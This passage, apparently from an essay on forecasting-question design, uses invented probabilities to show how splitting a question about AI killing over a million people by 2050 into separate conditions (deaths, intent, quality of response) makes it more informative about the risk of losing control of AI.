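The third question asks how much the response cut the risk rather than whether it cut it by at least 10%, so the answer would distinguish a 9% cut from a response that made things worse. It also needs a later deadline, because under the original wording a disaster in late 2049 would leave the panel almost no time to judge the response by 2050. The fourth question keeps a single number for people to trade on and quote, and its answer follows from the other three.

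Three yes-or-no conditions would normally need eight scenarios, but four are enough here because intentions and responses matter only if a disaster occurs. In this invented example, the forecaster's starting estimate of extinction is 2%. The chances are chosen to match the superforecasters' 6% for CX50 and the 75% on Metaculus.

| Outcome | Chance | P(U) | CX50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disaster with over a million deaths | 90% | 0.6% | No |
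| Disaster that people intended | 2% | 12% | No |
| Unintended disaster, good response | 2% | 1% | No |
| Unintended disaster, poor response | 6% | 20% | Yes |

A "no" answer to CX50 would lower this forecaster's estimate to 0.85%, even if someone had just deliberately used AI to kill a million people. With separate answers to each condition, the estimate in that case would rise to 12%.

The next table adds the answers one at a time. For the last row, suppose the 90% chance of no such disaster splits into a 10% chance that AI kills between 1,000 and a million people in one incident, in which case P(U) is 3%, and an 80% chance that it doesn't, in which case P(U) is 0.3%.

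| What the forecaster learns | POM |
|---|---|
| CX50's answer only | 22.4% |
| Whether AI killed over a million people | 23.9% |
| Also whether people intended it | 24.0% |
| Also whether the response was good | 27.1% |
| Also whether a smaller disaster killed at least 1,000 | 30.3% |

For this forecaster, asking only about the deaths is slightly more informative than asking all of CX50. The answer about the response adds 3.1 points, and counting smaller disasters adds another 3.3. A smaller disaster would raise the estimate from 2% to 3%, whereas a "no" on CX50 would have lowered it.

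Knowing whether people intended the disaster adds only 0.1 points, because the risk is 12% if they did and about 15% if they didn't. This forecaster could reasonably skip the panel on intentions. Someone who thinks a deliberate massacre is no evidence about the risk of losing control of AI would put those two figures much further apart, and would have more reason to pay for the panel.
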